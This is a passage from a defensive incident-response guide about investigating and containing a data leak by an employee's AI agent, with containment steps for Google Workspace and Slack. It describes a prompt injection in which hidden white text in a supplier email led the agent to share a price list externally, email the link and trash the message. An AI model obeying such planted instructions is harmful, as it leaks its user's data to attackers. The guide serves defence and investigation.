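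**Did the request cover the share?** Before mentioning the outside address, the investigator asks Dana what she wanted the agent to do, so as not to influence her answer. She describes only the summary, which matches the trace. No approval or company policy covers the share either, so it was almost certainly unsanctioned. The share would count as sanctioned if an earlier instruction in the same session had named the address. Prompt injection and agent error are both still possible causes.

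**What had the agent read?** Searching the trace for `files@outside.example` shows that it first appears in the supplier's message, beside an instruction to share the price list, email the link and move the message to Trash. The agent then took those three steps in that order, which is strong evidence of prompt injection rather than an error. The instruction is in white text on a white background in the original message, so Dana couldn't have seen it. If the address had appeared only in the supplier's signature, with no instruction, an error would be more likely.

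The investigator checks what else the session and the client ID did. They read the Slack summary for links or instructions that could affect colleagues' agents, and find only delivery dates. They also look for new forwarding rules, filters, scopes and saved tasks, and find none.

The read at 09:52 is still unexplained because it has no matching tool call. A thief could have a copy of the token even though the share came from an injection. The read came from an address the agent's maker normally uses, which makes theft less likely but doesn't rule it out. The maker then supplies the record of a background job that reindexes files after their sharing changes. The record matches the file and the time, so theft is no longer likely. If the read had come from Tor and the maker had no such job, the company would have a stolen token to deal with as well as the injection.

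**Did other users receive the same content?** Google's *Investigate reports of malicious emails* recommends searching for the message by recipient, subject and date, then removing the recipient filter to find everyone else who received it. Two of Dana's colleagues received the message. One has no agent, and the other's agent is due to read her mail at noon.

The investigator searches by message ID for precision, and also by sender and subject, because an ID search could miss copies that the attacker sent separately, each with its own ID. Google's *Gmail messages* lists a label condition that can find copies in Trash. Finally, the investigator searches the company's Drive and Gmail logs for the outside address and finds no other shares or emails. If several agents had sent different files to that address, the evidence of an attack would be even stronger.

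At 11:40 the investigator records the verdict that an attacker caused the share through prompt injection. The investigator still doesn't know who wrote the instruction. Someone may have hijacked the supplier's mailbox, so the company phones the supplier on a number from an old contract rather than one from the email.

### Asking the agent why it acted

Like OpenClaw's apology, the agent's explanation wouldn't be reliable evidence. If the investigator asked the agent why it had shared the file "by mistake", it might apologize for a mistake even though an attacker had made it share the file.

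Questioning the agent in the original session can also do harm, because it may still have its connectors and the hidden instruction in its context, and could follow the instruction again. It is safer to give a copy of the trace to a model without tools and ask it to list every passage that mentions the outside address. The investigator can then check each passage against the trace.

### Containment by cause

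Revoking a stolen token stops the thief from using it. An administrator can remove the application from Dana's account, but Google's *Manage a user's security settings* warns that the application will regain access if she signs in to it again. If the thief got the token by breaking into the agent's maker, the new token from that sign-in could be stolen too. In that case, the company should block the application by client ID until the maker has fixed the breach.

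Changing the password is a less reliable remedy. When a user does so, Google revokes the access and refresh tokens of applications that use mail scopes, except those built on its Apps Script, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. The FBI's warning that a malicious application keeps its access after a password change is therefore too broad for Gmail. But applications with access only to Drive stay connected, as the technology news site Notebookcheck points out.

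Stolen service account credentials take longer to contain. Google says that nobody can revoke a service account's short-lived access tokens, which last up to an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the company has extended them. The company also has to deal with the stolen key, or the thief can use it to get new tokens.

If the cause is a malicious application, an administrator can set its client ID to "Blocked" for the whole organisation. Removing it only from Dana's account would leave her colleagues exposed, and she could approve it again.

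After a prompt injection, revoking the token of Dana's agent isn't enough, because if she reconnected it, the agent could read the supplier's message again and repeat the share. The investigator therefore pauses her agent and the colleague's agent that is due to run at noon, then deletes the message from all three mailboxes. The investigator should check each search result before deleting anything, because a search for "December delivery dates" could also match genuine email. Google's deletion tool covers Gmail but not Google Groups, so someone has to check any group that received the message. The company also has to remove the instruction from anywhere the agent saved it, such as its memory or a task list.

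If the agent made a mistake, the company can narrow its permissions or require approval for some actions. Google's "Specific Google data" setting lets administrators limit an application to particular scopes. Dana's summary agent could keep permission to read mail but lose its access to Drive. This would also have prevented the share if an attacker was behind it, so the company can make the change before it determines the cause. An agent that does need to share files could ask for approval each time it adds someone outside the company.

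Google also lets administrators restrict a whole service, such as Drive, but this revokes the tokens of every application they haven't marked as trusted. Restricting Drive to stop a misbehaving agent could also stop a backup program that administrators forgot to mark as trusted.

None of these Google settings stops the agent in Slack, where it has a separate token. An administrator also has to remove its Slack access, and can check for `app_uninstalled` in the audit log to confirm the removal. Removing the person who installed the app may not be enough, because Slack has an `app_token_preserved` event for tokens that are kept after the installer is removed.

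### What the company can restore

| Damage | Who can undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A Drive file shared with an outsider | The owner or an administrator can remove access | None, but copies remain |
| A Drive file in Trash | The owner | 30 days |
| A permanently deleted Drive file | An administrator | 25 days after permanent deletion |
| A Gmail message in Trash | The user | 30 days |
| A permanently deleted Gmail message | An administrator | 25 days after permanent deletion |
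| A public link to a Slack file | The person who uploaded the file | None stated |

The limits for Google come from its *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users* and *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. The deadline for restoring a Drive file depends on when it is deleted from Trash. If an agent moves a file to Trash on 8 December, Drive deletes it on 7 January and an administrator can restore it until about 1 February. If the agent also empties the Trash on 8 December, the administrator has only until about 2 January.

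An administrator restores a user's Drive files by choosing a date range. This brings back everything the user permanently deleted in that period, including files they meant to delete. The files can take several days to reappear, and the user has to share them again. Drive's log can help reconstruct who had access.

Google allows only one restoration at a time, and starting a second stops one of them. Its help page doesn't specify whether this limit applies to each user or to the whole organisation. If it applies to the organisation, an attack that deleted files belonging to 40 employees could take weeks to undo.

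Gmail's restoration doesn't cover drafts, labels or messages deleted from the spam folder. An agent with write access only to drafts could still cause permanent loss by deleting them. Vault may keep older messages and files, but administrators can only export them, not put them back in the user's account.

According to Slack, any member can create an external link to a file in a public channel, but only the person who uploaded the file can revoke the link. If Dana's agent made a link to a colleague's file, the colleague would have to revoke it, or an administrator could delete the file.

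Deleting a file closes the link to it, but the file may then be impossible to recover, so the company should save a copy first. Salesforce's *Manage Data Retention* warns that nobody can recover files that a retention policy has deleted, and Slack's guide to files offers no way to restore a file that a person has deleted.

### Why outside copies remain

Once the recipient's mail server accepts the email from Dana's agent, the recipient has a separate copy on a system Dana's company doesn't control. Google's deletion tool removes messages from the company's own mailboxes, so using it on Dana's sent copy would remove evidence and leave the recipient's copy in place.

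The email contained a link to the price list, so removing the outsider's access to the file made the message nearly harmless. If the agent had attached the file instead, the recipient would have kept a copy whatever the company did in Drive.

The outsider copied the file at 09:17, seven minutes before the investigator removed access. The copy belongs to another organisation, so Dana's company can't delete it. The company can ask the recipient or their provider to delete it, but should assume the prices are no longer confidential. If the file had contained passwords, the company would also need to change them.

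### Automatic suspension and session resets

Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts* recommends suspending a compromised account before investigating it. Suspension resets the user's sign-in cookies and OAuth tokens, so it stops an attacker quickly. A company might therefore want to suspend users automatically whenever an alert like Dana's fires.

In Dana's case, suspension would do more harm than good. Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* explains that suspension blocks new email and makes Gmail and Drive unavailable to the user, but people who already have access to the user's shared files keep it. Dana would be unable to work or receive a supplier's order, while the outsider could still open the price list. The hidden instruction would also remain in her colleagues' mailboxes.

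Automatic suspension would disrupt work because of false alerts. If each of the 500 or so daily false alerts in the earlier example suspended a different person for half an hour, employees would lose 250 hours of work a day. Even if the company required two independent signals for each task, it would lock out an innocent person on most days. When a share is unexpected, it would be better to remove the new access automatically and ask the user about it. Google's activity rules can't do this for Drive events, so the company would need its own script.

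Slack's automatic response to anomalies is milder. It ends the user's sessions, but the user can sign back in immediately, so a false alarm causes little disruption. A thief who has only a stolen session cookie loses access, but one who also has the user's login details could sign in again.

Slack bases its download thresholds on each organisation's history and claims that this significantly reduces false alarms, but it gives no rate. It also checks earlier sessions so that it doesn't keep signing out a legitimate user. A company can estimate its own false-alarm rate by reviewing the `user_sessions_reset_by_anomaly_event_response` events, which record the anomaly and the session behind each reset.

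These resets don't apply to Slack applications, so they wouldn't stop Dana's agent. Administrators can also end a user's sessions by hand or through Slack's *admin.users.session.reset method*, but the method's documentation describes signing out a user, not revoking an application's token. If the agent has its own token, the company should assume it can keep posting after Dana is signed out.
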